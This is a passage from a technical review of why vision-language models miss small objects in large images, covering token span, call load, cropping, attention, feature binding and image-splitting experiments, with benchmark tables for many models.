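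Adding white borders to an image increases the number of tokens without changing the picture's own pixels. Borders on all sides reduce accuracy by at most about 10%. Borders in only one direction, which make the image very long or very tall, reduce it by 5 to 18%, although they add fewer tokens. If extra empty tokens were the main problem, borders on all sides should have done more harm. Schild and de Melo attribute the drop to the way models encode the position of each patch, which works less well for unusual image shapes.

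### From printed text to natural objects

The effects found in experiments with text seem to run in the same direction for objects such as birds, cars and road signs. Fan and colleagues varied the size of pictured objects and arrows, and accuracy fell as these shrank, as it did with digits.

The size thresholds for reading printed characters do not carry over to questions about objects. In Fan and colleagues' tests of LLaVA, accuracy reached its lowest level when the object was about a tenth of the image's width and height. For LLaVA-1.5, which receives 336 by 336 pixels, that is about 34 pixels, nearly six times the height of the smallest digits that the five models read well. Vohra and Xu found a similar mismatch in current models. The median target in V* measures 36 pixels across its shorter side, far more than Claude and Gemini need to read a printed letter, yet adding enlarged tiles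 still raised their accuracy on V* by 8 to 18 points. They conclude that a size just large enough for reading print is "far from enough" for answering a question about an object.

The difference makes sense because printed characters have sharp edges and strong contrast, and they come from a short list that models have seen many times in training. A distant dog may be partly hidden or close in colour to the grass. Qwen-VL-Chat, which was little affected by small sizes, had also been trained heavily on text, and practice with fonts may not help a model recognize small animals.

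*The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) combines letters, simple shapes and objects in one test, FineSightBench. The targets measure 4 to 48 pixels on a 448-by-448-pixel canvas, which most models accept without shrinking. Recognition stopped improving at about 12 pixels, less than the width of a single image patch in many models. This suggests that isolated drawings are closer to print than to objects in a crowded photograph in the size needed for recognition.

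In Li and colleagues' test, questions about counting, order and spatial relations remained difficult for the models even when the targets were much larger than 12 pixels. A model can therefore recognize each small object and still fail a question about several of them. Experiments from 2026, described in the next section, vary token span and call load separately.

### Cropping to the answer

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) divided TextVQA questions by the share of the image that the answer's text covers: under 0.5% (small), 0.5 to 5% (medium) and over 5% (large). Each model answered every question twice, once from the photograph alone and once with an added square crop around the answer, enlarged to the model's input size. The table shows accuracy without and with the crop.

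| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

The gains from cropping show that the models could answer many of these questions once they had a better view. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues take the gains as proof that size causes the errors, but a crop also restores detail, removes other text and marks where the answer is. If cropping only made up for small size, models should score about as well on small text with a crop as on large text without one. All five models scored higher on the cropped small text, InstructBLIP by 24 points. The digit experiments are better evidence that size matters by itself, and later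 work has separated the effects of zooming.

Cropping can also correct a confused category. When asked for the type of bird in a photograph containing a small egret, BLIP-2 answered "white". As the researchers cropped closer to the bird, "egret" became steadily more probable. The model could name an egret, but the bird in the full photograph was too small to provide enough detail.

### Attention to the right region

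A model might miss a small object because it fails to find it, or because it finds it but cannot make out the detail. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tried to tell these apart using attention, the set of weights by which each layer of a language model draws more on some tokens than on others. They recorded the weights on each part of the image at the moment the model began its answer. Some parts attract attention whatever the question is, so they made two corrections:

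relative attention = attention with the question ÷ attention with the request "Write a general description of the image."

attention ratio = relative attention inside the answer's box ÷ average for all boxes of the same size

A ratio of 2 means the right region received twice the average attention. In BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues conclude that the models "know where to look" but fail to make out detail.

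This claim is stronger than the measurement supports. The ratio is an average over thousands of questions, so it can be high even if attention misses the target in many of them. Much of a typical photograph also contains no text, so on a question about text, a model that attends to every sign in the street would score above 1 without having picked out the right one.

Studies of individual answers have more mixed results. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 errors LLaVA-1.5 made when asked whether an object was present. In only about 15% of them was attention concentrated on exactly the right object. The study also found almost no correlation between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was correct. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, found a modest correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and success.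 When models chose a wrong option, they had attended to it and to the correct one about equally. Models may therefore attend to the right answer without distinguishing it from a look-alike.

A model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly for reasons other than lost detail. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a photograph of a dog with a clearly visible collar. PaliGemma, an open model, concentrated its attention on one region but answered that there was no collar. The correct word, "yes", became more probable through the first ten layers but was suppressed at layer 14. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B attending to the relevant part of altered images, such as animals with three legs, and still giving a wrong count. The likely cause is the model's memory of what is typical.

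*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that a model's deeper layers often focus on the relevant evidence even when its answer is wrong, and that highlighting this evidence improved the answers. Highlighting does not restore lost pixels, so where it helped, the model already had the information it needed. High attention to a small object therefore cannot, on its own, show whether the object's details reached the model.

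### Crops chosen from attention and gradients

Attention can still help choose where to crop. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues built three training-free methods that each turn the model's internal signals into a map of the image.

1. Relative attention uses the first formula above.
2. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by how much a small increase in it would raise the probability of the model's preferred answer, and ignores weights that would lower it.
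3. The pure gradient method measures how strongly that probability responds to changes in each pixel, and ignores flat areas such as blue sky.

The program then slides windows of several sizes over the map and finds the position with the highest total for each size. From these, it keeps the window that stands out most from its immediate surroundings. The model receives this crop with the original image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

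| Model and test | No crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted attention | Pure gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 47.8 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 51.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, V* | 42.4 | 62.3 | 57.1 | 46.1 |
| InstructBLIP, TextVQA | 33.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 42.2 |
| InstructBLIP, V* | 35.6 | 42.4 | 37.7 | 37.2 |

On GQA, where most targets are large, accuracy rose by less than one point. On TextVQA, the attention-based crops improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy about half as much as crops placed around the known answer did. Crops chosen by separate detection tools helped less, adding less than two points.

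The V* result shows the limits of attention for very small targets. The benchmark's photographs are so large that an object can disappear when LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them to 336 pixels, so the researchers cut each one into blocks and computed an attention map for each block. Without this step, relative attention raised the score only from 42.4% to 47.6%, about ten more correct answers out of 191. Most of the 20-point gain therefore depended on showing the model every part of the photograph up close before using its attention to choose a crop.

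The attention-based methods add about one second per question for LLaVA-1.5 on a graphics processor. They require access to the model's weights, which commercial services do not offer. Because they select a single region, they help less with counting and with relations between objects that are far apart.

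## What a fixed token budget implies, and a test on twelve models

Cropping a single region does little to help someone find every instance of an object, such as all the light switches on a building plan. Shi and colleagues studied this task in October 2026. They propose that a model misses a target either because the target's token span is too small or because the call load is too high, meaning that the model must search and report too much in one request.

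In their tests, each request contained a picture of one target symbol and a larger image, and the model had to return the number of matching symbols in the larger image and the centre of each. A returned point counted as correct if it lay within half a symbol's width of a true centre. Recall is the share of targets found, precision is the share of returned points that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The team sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. The 3,398 images included architectural drawings, floor plans, photographs and 2,769 artificial images in which the team controlled the number, size and surroundings of the symbols.

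### Two bounds from the token budget

The first bound gives the largest token span a target can have when the model receives the whole image in one request.

1. If the model receives s pixels for each native pixel along a side, an image of W by H native pixels arrives as W × H × s² pixels.
2. One token covers t × t of these pixels, so the image uses at least W × H × (s ÷ t)² tokens. This cannot exceed the budget N, so s ÷ t is at most √(N ÷ (W × H)).
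3. The token span S of a target m pixels across is m × s ÷ t. Therefore:

S ≤ m × √(N ÷ (W × H))

The same relation gives the price of a chosen span. To reach a span of S, s ÷ t has to equal S ÷ m, so each native pixel uses (S ÷ m)² tokens. The whole image then needs at least this many tokens:

(W × H ÷ m²) × S²

Doubling the token budget therefore raises the span by at most 41%, while doubling the span quadruples the cost.

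Shi and colleagues give the example of an architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, about 86.5 million in all, with symbols 74 pixels across. If a service shrinks the drawing to 2,500 tokens, each 32 pixels wide, each symbol has a span of 74 × √(2,500 ÷ 86.5 million), or 0.40 tokens, and is about 13 pixels wide. A span of 1.5 tokens would need 86.5 million ÷ 74² × 1.5², or about 35,000 tokens. That is 14 times as many, and more than OpenAI's default setting accepts for one image.

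The user then has to split the drawing into several views. At a span of 1.5, a square view of 2,500 tokens is 50 tokens wide and covers about 2,470 native pixels. If neighbouring views overlap by one symbol, each adds about 2,390 pixels, so the drawing needs five columns and four rows. These 20 views use about 49,000 tokens. The overlaps raise the theoretical minimum to about 37,000 tokens, and most of the difference between these two totals comes from views that extend past the edge of the drawing.

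Gemini instead pads every image to a square and gives it the same number of tokens, about 33 per side by default. Of the image's two dimensions, only the longer one then affects a symbol's span. In this drawing the span would be 74 × 33 ÷ 11,236, or 0.22. A smaller view uses just as many tokens but gives each symbol a larger span.

### How much span a model needs

The bounds are arithmetic and hold for any model, but they do not establish what span is enough. To measure that, Shi and colleagues placed eight targets and eight look-alikes on a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel canvas and varied the symbols' size. Recall rose gradually with span. Gemini 2.5 Flash found half the targets at a span of 1.28 and Qwen3-VL at 0.54, while GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so at less than 0.3. The team chose 1.5 as a standard for splitting because it exceeds the half-recall point of every model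 tested.

Gemini 3.8 Flash allowed a more direct test, because the user can change its token budget without changing the image or the question. Its recall of 8-pixel symbols was 0.44 with about 257 tokens, 0.54 with 1,090 and 0.71 with 2,210. Call load stayed the same, so it cannot explain the rise. But a larger budget may also preserve more detail.

Enlarging the images without adding detail helps separate the two. Doubling the width and height of images with 8-pixel symbols raised GPT-5.6's recall from 0.65 to 0.83 but left Claude Sonnet 5.5's almost unchanged, going from 0.65 to 0.62. GPT-5.6 could therefore use extra tokens even when they carried no new detail.

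### Call load

To test call load, the team kept the canvas and the 40-pixel symbols the same and increased the number of targets from 2 to 96, with an equal number of look-alikes. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were 2, but only 22% when there were 96. With 96 targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62%, GPT-5.4 85%, GPT-5.6 99% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 100%.

The output limit does not explain the misses. Across the experiment, 335 of 336 answers ended normally, and the longest visible one used 3,428 of the 8,192 tokens allowed. Some models stopped listing early, some placed points less precisely, and some reported look-alikes.

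A second test used 14 large architectural drawings. The team cut them into tiles and packed one, two, four or eight tiles into each image, keeping the symbols' span the same for GPT-5.6. Its recall was 0.77 with one tile, 0.74 with two, 0.68 with four and 0.47 with eight. A request with eight tiles had a median of four targets, while GPT-5.6 had found 96 on a plain canvas. This suggests that searching through dense linework adds to the difficulty, not just listing the results. The unfamiliar layout, with grey lines between unrelated pieces of a drawing, may also have lowered recall.

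The team also tested floor plans, which do not have that layout. It scored only the first of nine blocks, once when the model received that block alone and once when it received all nine in one image. GPT-5.6's F1 on the first block was 0.22 lower with all nine. The larger image also reduced the span, but F1 fell just as much (0.23) on the plans where the span stayed above 1.

Shi and colleagues also calculate how much information a correct answer must contain. For n randomly placed targets in an area A, with each point allowed an error of r pixels, a complete answer needs about

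n × log₂(A ÷ (n × π × r²)) bits.

With 40-pixel symbols on the 1,024-pixel canvas, 2 targets need about 17 bits and 96 need about 300. Bits measure part of the call load, but nobody knows how many a given model can deliver in one answer. Call load is therefore less precisely defined than token span. The user can compute the span beforehand, but the load depends on the number of targets, the area, the look-alikes and the linework together. The load half of the account is also harder to disprove, because a failure at a generous span can always be attributed to load.

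A model can also find every object and then misreport the total, so a wrong total is weak evidence that it missed anything. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 on an artificial scene with 173 shapes of five kinds. The model correctly listed all 173 positions, but the totals it gave in the same answer added up to 188. Across 50 such scenes, its list was perfect in 20, and its totals were wrong in 19 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists, all with wrong totals. Asking for a list first and having a program count the entries reduced the counting error by 85% for GPT-6.1 and 99% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

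### Mixed-up features and the binding problem

Call load describes when models fail, but not why. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cause from cognitive science called the binding problem. A system that represents colour and shape separately has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. When there are many objects, it can attach a feature to the wrong object. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may report a yellow X. People make similar errors when they only glance at a scene, and avoid them by attending to objects one at a time.

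The team tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four found a green circle among red circles with perfect accuracy, even with 50 of them. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. Burden and colleagues' later search tests, described in the previous section, show the same contrast. The number of objects alone cannot explain the drop, since the easy search had just as many.

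In another test, the models had to describe scenes of 10 to 15 shapes. They made the most errors in scenes with many sets of three objects like the X and the triangles, in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. Showing pairs of objects in separate images raised GPT-4V's accuracy in naming all the colours and shapes from 85% to 100%.

The counting results fit the explanation less well. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so these errors need a broader explanation, such as similar objects merging or the model failing to track which ones it has counted. Campbell and colleagues define "interference" broadly enough to include such causes.

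Later work examined the internal workings of open models. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traced binding errors to failures in an internal system that marks objects by their position. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none.

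They then trained two versions of the model on scenes with up to ten objects, one to state the count directly and the other to write each object's coordinates, colour and shape before counting. On scenes with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger counts, while the version that listed objects continued to do well. This supports the view that working through objects in turn avoids interference. It is weaker evidence that binding causes the misses in large drawings, because the training scenes contained only simple shapes and the longer answer also gives the model more computation.

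Unlike call load, the binding account blames shared features, so it predicts that 96 targets among unrelated shapes should be easier than 96 among look-alikes. Shi and colleagues increased targets and look-alikes together, so their counts cannot test this prediction. Separate views are the remedy under both accounts, because they leave fewer similar objects in each request.

### When splitting cannot lower recall

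Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image cannot lower expected recall under three conditions.

- No view zooms out: every object has at least the span it had in the whole image.
- Neighbouring views overlap by at least one object, so every object lies completely inside some view.
- The model is monotone: on average, giving a target more tokens does not hurt, and neither does removing other content from the request.

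The proof assigns each target to one view that contains it completely. Cropping the image to that view without changing the scale keeps the span the same and reduces the content, so by monotonicity the model finds at least as many of the targets assigned to it as before. Enlarging the view to its final scale increases the span, which also cannot reduce the number found. Summing over the views gives the result.

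Both rules about the views are necessary. A model that recognizes symbols only when their span is at least as large as in the whole image is monotone, but it recognizes none in views that zoom out. Monotonicity also does not cover an object that a border has cut in two.

The result rules out an expected loss but does not guarantee a gain. It also does not cover false reports, for which the team derives a separate limit. Suppose the whole-image request finds 25 of 100 targets and returns 10 wrong points. Splitting can then add up to (100 + 10) ÷ 25, or 4.4, wrong points for each extra target found without lowering F1. When the first request finds nearly everything, the limit is close to one.

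The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the model is monotone, which only experiments can check. The team made 40 comparisons on 12 artificial images, testing five predictions on each of eight models. The predicted difference was statistically clear in 24 comparisons, and none clearly contradicted the prediction. With only 12 images, however, the test could easily miss a small violation. For GPT-6.1, for example, safe splitting changed recall by 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.26.

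### Where splitting or extra pixels lowered recall

Another 89 comparisons from the team's other experiments included four clear violations, all with OpenAI models that received larger images than in the standard tests. On the 14 large drawings, GPT-5.6 with reasoning had an F1 of 0.89 when the long side was 1,600 pixels. Its F1 was 0.33 at native resolution, even though each symbol had more tokens. It often reported about the right number of symbols but in the wrong places, and no shift or rescaling of its coordinates corrected the answers. A user should therefore compare both settings on a few images before relying on the high-resolution one.

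Splitting an image can also shrink the target without the user noticing. One common recipe first rescales the image so that the target is 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. On large drawings, this enlarges the symbols compared with sending the whole image. On a small drawing with 142-pixel symbols, it reduced their span from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Where this recipe shrank the target, recall was lower in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data, and clearly lower in 12 of them.

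It is just as easy to forget to overlap the tiles. Without overlap, a 2-by-2 grid split 9 to 19% of the targets in the test images, and a 4-by-4 grid split 29 to 49%.

The table pools results for eight models on drawings, floor plans and photographs. The eight do not include GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. Each range covers images with different numbers of targets.

| Span in the whole image | Change in recall when no view zooms out |
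|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | +0.26 to +0.46 |
| 0.5 to 1 | +0.14 to +0.43 |
| 1 to 1.5 | +0.10 to +0.23 |
| 1.5 to 3 | +0.07 to +0.17 |
| 3 or more | −0.04 to +0.10 |

Splits that zoomed out lowered recall by 0.01 to 0.22. Most tiles in these comparisons did not overlap, so the gains could have been somewhat larger with overlap.

### Results on drawings and floor plans

The team turned the conditions into a rule. The user takes a span of 1.5, or the whole image's span if that is larger, and cuts the largest views that fit the token budget, with an overlap of one target. They tested the rule on 34 drawings from LegendSpot, the team's own benchmark of architectural drawings, and on 60 floor plans of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, each assembled from nine blocks. Each table cell gives the result for the whole image, then for the split. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

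| Model | Drawings: recall | Drawings: F1 | Token cost | Floor plans: recall | Floor plans: F1 | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 8.6 times | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 4.4 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 5.2 times | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 3.1 times |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 → 0.98* | 0.85 → 0.94* | 7.5 times | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.63* | 6.7 times |
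| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 → 0.56* | 0.37 → 0.56* | 6.1 times | 0.05 → 0.12* | 0.06 → 0.15* | 3.5 times |

On the drawings, GPT-6.1 had almost no room to improve, so paying 8.6 times as much made little sense. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is less certain, because the interval for its change in recall runs from just below zero to 0.20. Qwen3-VL improved clearly but still missed 44% of the symbols.

The floor plans were much harder, and splitting them helped these four models little. Of the four, only Qwen3-VL had a clear rise in recall, and it still missed 88% of the targets. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash gained more, with recall rising from 0.25 to 0.43. For GPT-6.1, 49 of the 60 plans fitted into a single view at the chosen span, so the rule mostly enlarged the plans without changing the call load. Load probably still limited Qwen3-VL, whose recall was 11 percentage points higher with the 44-pixel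 recipe's smaller tiles.

The example symbol may be another cause. It came from the first block of each plan, and 49% of the matching symbols in the other blocks differed from it by more than 20% in size. Template matching, an older method that slides the example across the image to find close copies, scored an F1 of 0.87 on the drawings but only 0.18 on the full floor plans. A model may therefore reject some true matches that look too different from the example, and neither more tokens nor less content would fix that.

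The coordinate format a model uses can matter more than splitting. When asked for pixel coordinates on whole drawings, Gemini 4 mixed pixels with a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the best interpretation of its answers gave a recall of 0.53. Asking for the 0-to-1,000 scale raised recall to 0.85 on the same drawings, a larger gain than splitting later produced.

### Letting the model choose its views

Shi and colleagues also gave four models a tool that returned any part of the original image on request, up to 20 times. The table gives F1 on the 14 large drawings. Each model used the same reasoning setting throughout. The tiles come from the 44-pixel recipe or, for Gemini, a version adapted to its fixed token budget.

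| Model | Whole image | Tiles cut by the user | Model with zoom tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.6 zoomed 11 times per drawing on average, and on several drawings it began by splitting the whole sheet into a regular grid of crops. Gemini 3.8 Flash counted about as accurately with the zoom tool as with tiles, but only 64% of its points were close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% for tiles. Qwen3-VL had the same problem, with 21% for the tool and 70% for tiles. With the tool, both models had to convert positions in a crop to positions in the full drawing themselves, whereas a program does this when the user cuts the tiles.

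The team changed one step of zooming at a time to find out which ones helped. Cropping a region from the shrunken overview without enlarging it, which only lowers the load, gave no clear gain. Enlarging those crops raised GPT-5.6's F1 by 0.11, and replacing them with native pixels added only 0.01. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the switch to native pixels gave a clear gain, of 0.09. Zooming can therefore help different models for different reasons, even on the same drawings.

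A model that chooses its own views still has to use tokens to search. If a target could be anywhere and the model recognizes the target only when it spans enough tokens, the model must examine the whole area at about that resolution. The formal version of this bound depends on how recognition declines as targets span fewer tokens. The bound becomes useless if a model can still find a fair share of targets that span very few tokens.

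### What changed between generations

Newer models need less span, handle more targets per request, or both. The second column below gives the span at which a model's recall and precision both reached 0.9 on artificial images. The third gives recall in a separate test with a fixed span of 1.5.

| Model | Span needed | Recall with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 0.91 of 128; 0.34 of 256 |
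| GPT-6.1 | 0.57 | 1.00 of 324 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | at least 0.97 up to 128; 0.83 of 196 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.77 of 32; 0.67 of 42 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.29 | 0.99 of 42 |
| Qwen3-VL | not reached at 2.8 | 0.77 of 32; 0.39 of 64 |

Gemini 4 receives the same number of tokens as Gemini 3.8 Flash but needs less than half the span, so the gain must come from the model. For the drawing with 74-pixel symbols, this would reduce the number of views from 12 to 2 if the thresholds from artificial images held there. GPT-6.1 improved mainly in the number of targets it can handle. Its span is close to GPT-5.6's, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. At 196 targets, Claude Opus 5.5 found every target in ten images and returned an empty list for the other two, so its score there doesn't reflect a gradual decline.

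GPT-5.5 scored no higher than GPT-5.4 on whole drawings, so not every new release was better. Some gains also have several possible causes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's F1 on large drawings was 0.53 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but Sonnet 5.5 also had three times the token budget and used reasoning.

Training cannot change the two bounds for a given token budget and target size. It also cannot restore detail lost when the image is shrunk, and drawing a grid on the shrunken image adds no information about the targets. Shi and colleagues conclude that splitting images will never become obsolete, because images can be arbitrarily large while each request has a limit.

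That is true of maps, tissue slides and engineering drawings, but ordinary photographs have a limited size. The 60-pixel sign in a 12-megapixel photo has a span of 1.9 at GPT-6.1 Sol's default setting, well above the 0.57 the model needed for symbols. For such photos, better models and larger budgets may well make splitting mostly unnecessary, at least for objects as distinct as these symbols.

### How far symbol-finding speaks for ordinary questions

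The theory covers any task in which each object has one position and one answer that depends only on the object's immediate surroundings. That includes reading the fields of a form, labelling cells under a microscope and listing the buttons on a screen. It does not cover questions that relate objects in different views, such as whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle.

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025) show how much accuracy a model can lose without an overview of the image. They trained versions of a small model that received an image as separate tiles. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, accuracy was 54.1% with the whole image, 38.5% with nine tiles and 53.8% with nine tiles plus a reduced view of the whole. On TextVQA, accuracy was 53.0% with the whole image and 49.6% with tiles plus the reduced view. These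 models were much weaker than current ones and joined the tiles in a simple way, so the size of the loss may be different in current models, but they probably also need an overview to answer questions about relations.

The results extend to photographs when the task is to find many similar objects. Shi and colleagues used photos from FSC-147, an object-counting dataset. For those with the smallest objects, dividing an enlarged photo into four tiles at the same scale raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.73 for GPT-5.6 and from 0.53 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For large objects, the gain was at most 0.02. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect, as instructions written for engineering drawings reduced GPT-5.6's F1 on undivided photos of small objects from 0.51 to 0.25.

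Tests on screenshots support the same conclusion for a single target. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, a second look at an enlarged crop reduced the share of wrong clicks by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but made no clear difference for GPT-6.1.

Most small-object questions are about one thing, such as the colour of a bag, so the answer needs to contain little information. Context also narrows the search, since a road sign is unlikely to be in the sky. The number of tokens needed to examine a whole image at a high span is therefore a rough upper limit for such questions. But recognition can be harder than in the drawings. Vohra and Xu found that models gain from zooming in on objects far larger than readable print, which suggests that a span sufficient for a line symbol may be too small for a bag in a crowd.

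The symbol tests also provide little evidence about confused categories. The model always received a picture of what it should find, so it had to match shapes and reject look-alikes but never had to recall a name. A larger span can make visible the bill that distinguishes two albatross species, but the model must still recall which name goes with that bill.

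## Experiments on why zooming in corrects an answer

Like the TextVQA crops described earlier, any zoom changes several things at once. Besides restoring lost detail and removing the surroundings, it runs the vision encoder again and spreads the region over more visual tokens. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why it helps:

- Lost detail: shrinking the image removed what the model needed.
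- Too few tokens: the detail survived, but the object covered too few visual tokens for the model to use it.
- Distraction: the rest of the image interfered.
- Unused evidence: the model's tokens already held the answer, but the model did not draw on them.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. The model needs to go back to the original image only if detail was lost, and it doesn't need a second image if it already had the evidence but failed to use it.

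### Lost detail

Models do better when they receive more of the original pixels. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the photographs from V* at several sizes. It answered 48% of the questions correctly with 1/17 of the original pixels, 70% with 1/4 and 79% at full size. On TextVQA, its accuracy rose from 44% with 1/18 of the pixels to 76% at full size.

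A larger image also gives the object more tokens, so these averages fit the second explanation just as well. Single cases are clearer, such as a V* photograph of a spider on a sail. When the researchers shrank the photograph to 17 times fewer pixels, the model called the spider a bird, and it kept doing so when they isolated or enlarged that part of the shrunken image. It answered correctly only when they showed it the original pixels.

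### Too few tokens

An early test of this explanation came from Thapa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dragonfly*. Their vision-language model used a CLIP encoder that accepts only 336 by 336 pixels and turns them into 576 tokens. They trained three versions of the model:

1. One received the whole image, shrunk to 336 by 336 pixels.
2. One received the same shrunken image enlarged to 672 by 672 pixels, with each quarter encoded separately.
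3. One received the original image resized directly to 672 by 672 pixels, again in quarters.

For the versions with quarters, the team averaged neighbouring tokens until 576 remained, so all three language models received the same number.

| Test | Shrunken image | Shrunken, then enlarged | From the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 40.0 | 57.4 | 61.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 21.6 | 52.4 | 56.6 |
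| GQA (everyday photographs) | 49.5 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 83.4 | 85.1 | 86.8 |

Enlarging the shrunken image adds no detail, yet it produced 82% of the total gain on TextVQA and 88% on ChartQA. The language model always received 576 tokens, so the bottleneck was probably in the encoder, which extracted more from the same pixels when each letter covered more patches.

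Each version was trained separately, so the comparison shows what such a model can learn but not why an already trained model fails on a given photograph. Some already trained models also benefit from enlarged images. GPT-5.6, for example, found more symbols in them.

### A distracting background

Liu, Hu and colleagues argue in *HiDe* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) that background matters more than object size. Enlarging whole V* images gave no stable gain and sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about several objects. They then kept the resolution fixed and masked more and more of the area outside the labelled targets, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. It rose further when they trimmed away the masked area, which reduced the number of tokens, and fell when they added more blank space.

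Their method, HiDe, uses the attention of each meaningful word in the question to locate the relevant regions. It packs these regions into a compact image that preserves their relative positions, and gives the model both this image and the original. On V*, HiDe raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 79.1% to 92.1% and that of InternVL3-8B from 80.6% to 91.6%. When the team placed the regions one after another instead of preserving their layout, accuracy on questions about position fell from 88.2% to 73.7%, while accuracy on questions about attributes such as colour stayed at 94.8%. The team chose HiDe's settings on V* itself, which probably inflates these scores, but the same settings also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 5.7 and 7.5 points on the two versions of HR-Bench.

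The masking test, like Schild and de Melo's painted photographs, also shows the model where to look. The enlargement test cannot show what enlarging only the target would do, because enlarging the whole image increases the tokens for the target and the background in the same proportion. The masking result also conflicts with *Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that moderate masking helped but heavy masking hurt. Xianjie Liu is a lead author of both papers.

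### Evidence held but not used

Models often attend to the right region even when they answer wrongly, so two methods from 2026 reuse tokens the model has already computed.

Shi, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*, chose the relevant region of each V* photograph by hand and inserted its stored tokens into the model's input a second time. This raised accuracy by 3%, or about five or six questions, without any training. They then trained models to call up such tokens while reasoning, a method called SIEVE. SIEVE raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* from 82.7% to 88.0%, but ordinary reinforcement learning without stored tokens reached 86.9%, only two questions fewer. The tokens seem to have helped more on MME-RealWorld-Lite, another test of detailed photographs, where SIEVE scored 56.4% and ordinary reinforcement learning 48.7%.

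Inserting tokens from random parts of the image instead substantially lowered accuracy on V*, so SIEVE's result depends on what the tokens contain. Results are mixed on whether stored tokens can replace a zoom. ZoomEye, a method that searches an image by zooming, scored 90.1% on V* with Qwen3-VL-4B, ahead of SIEVE's 85.9%. With the 8B model, ZoomEye scored only 78.3%.

Mao and colleagues tested which visual tokens carry the evidence for an answer at each layer of the language model. They tried keeping only the tokens from the target's box, keeping an equal number of random tokens, and removing only the target's tokens. At most layers, the target's tokens alone gave better answers than the random ones, and sometimes better than the complete set. Removing the target's tokens lowered accuracy, especially in the early and middle layers, even though far more tokens remained than in the other two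 tests.

Mao and colleagues' method intervenes once, at a middle layer. It keeps the tokens that the question's words attend to most and replaces the rest with averages over patches of background. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 79.1% to 89.0% on V* without encoding anything a second time. Qwen3-VL-8B gained less, rising from 82.7% to 85.3%, and one of the five models did not improve. Because the method thins out the background, its success also supports the distraction explanation. Mao and colleagues say that the method cannot restore information the encoder has lost.

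### Changing only the second look

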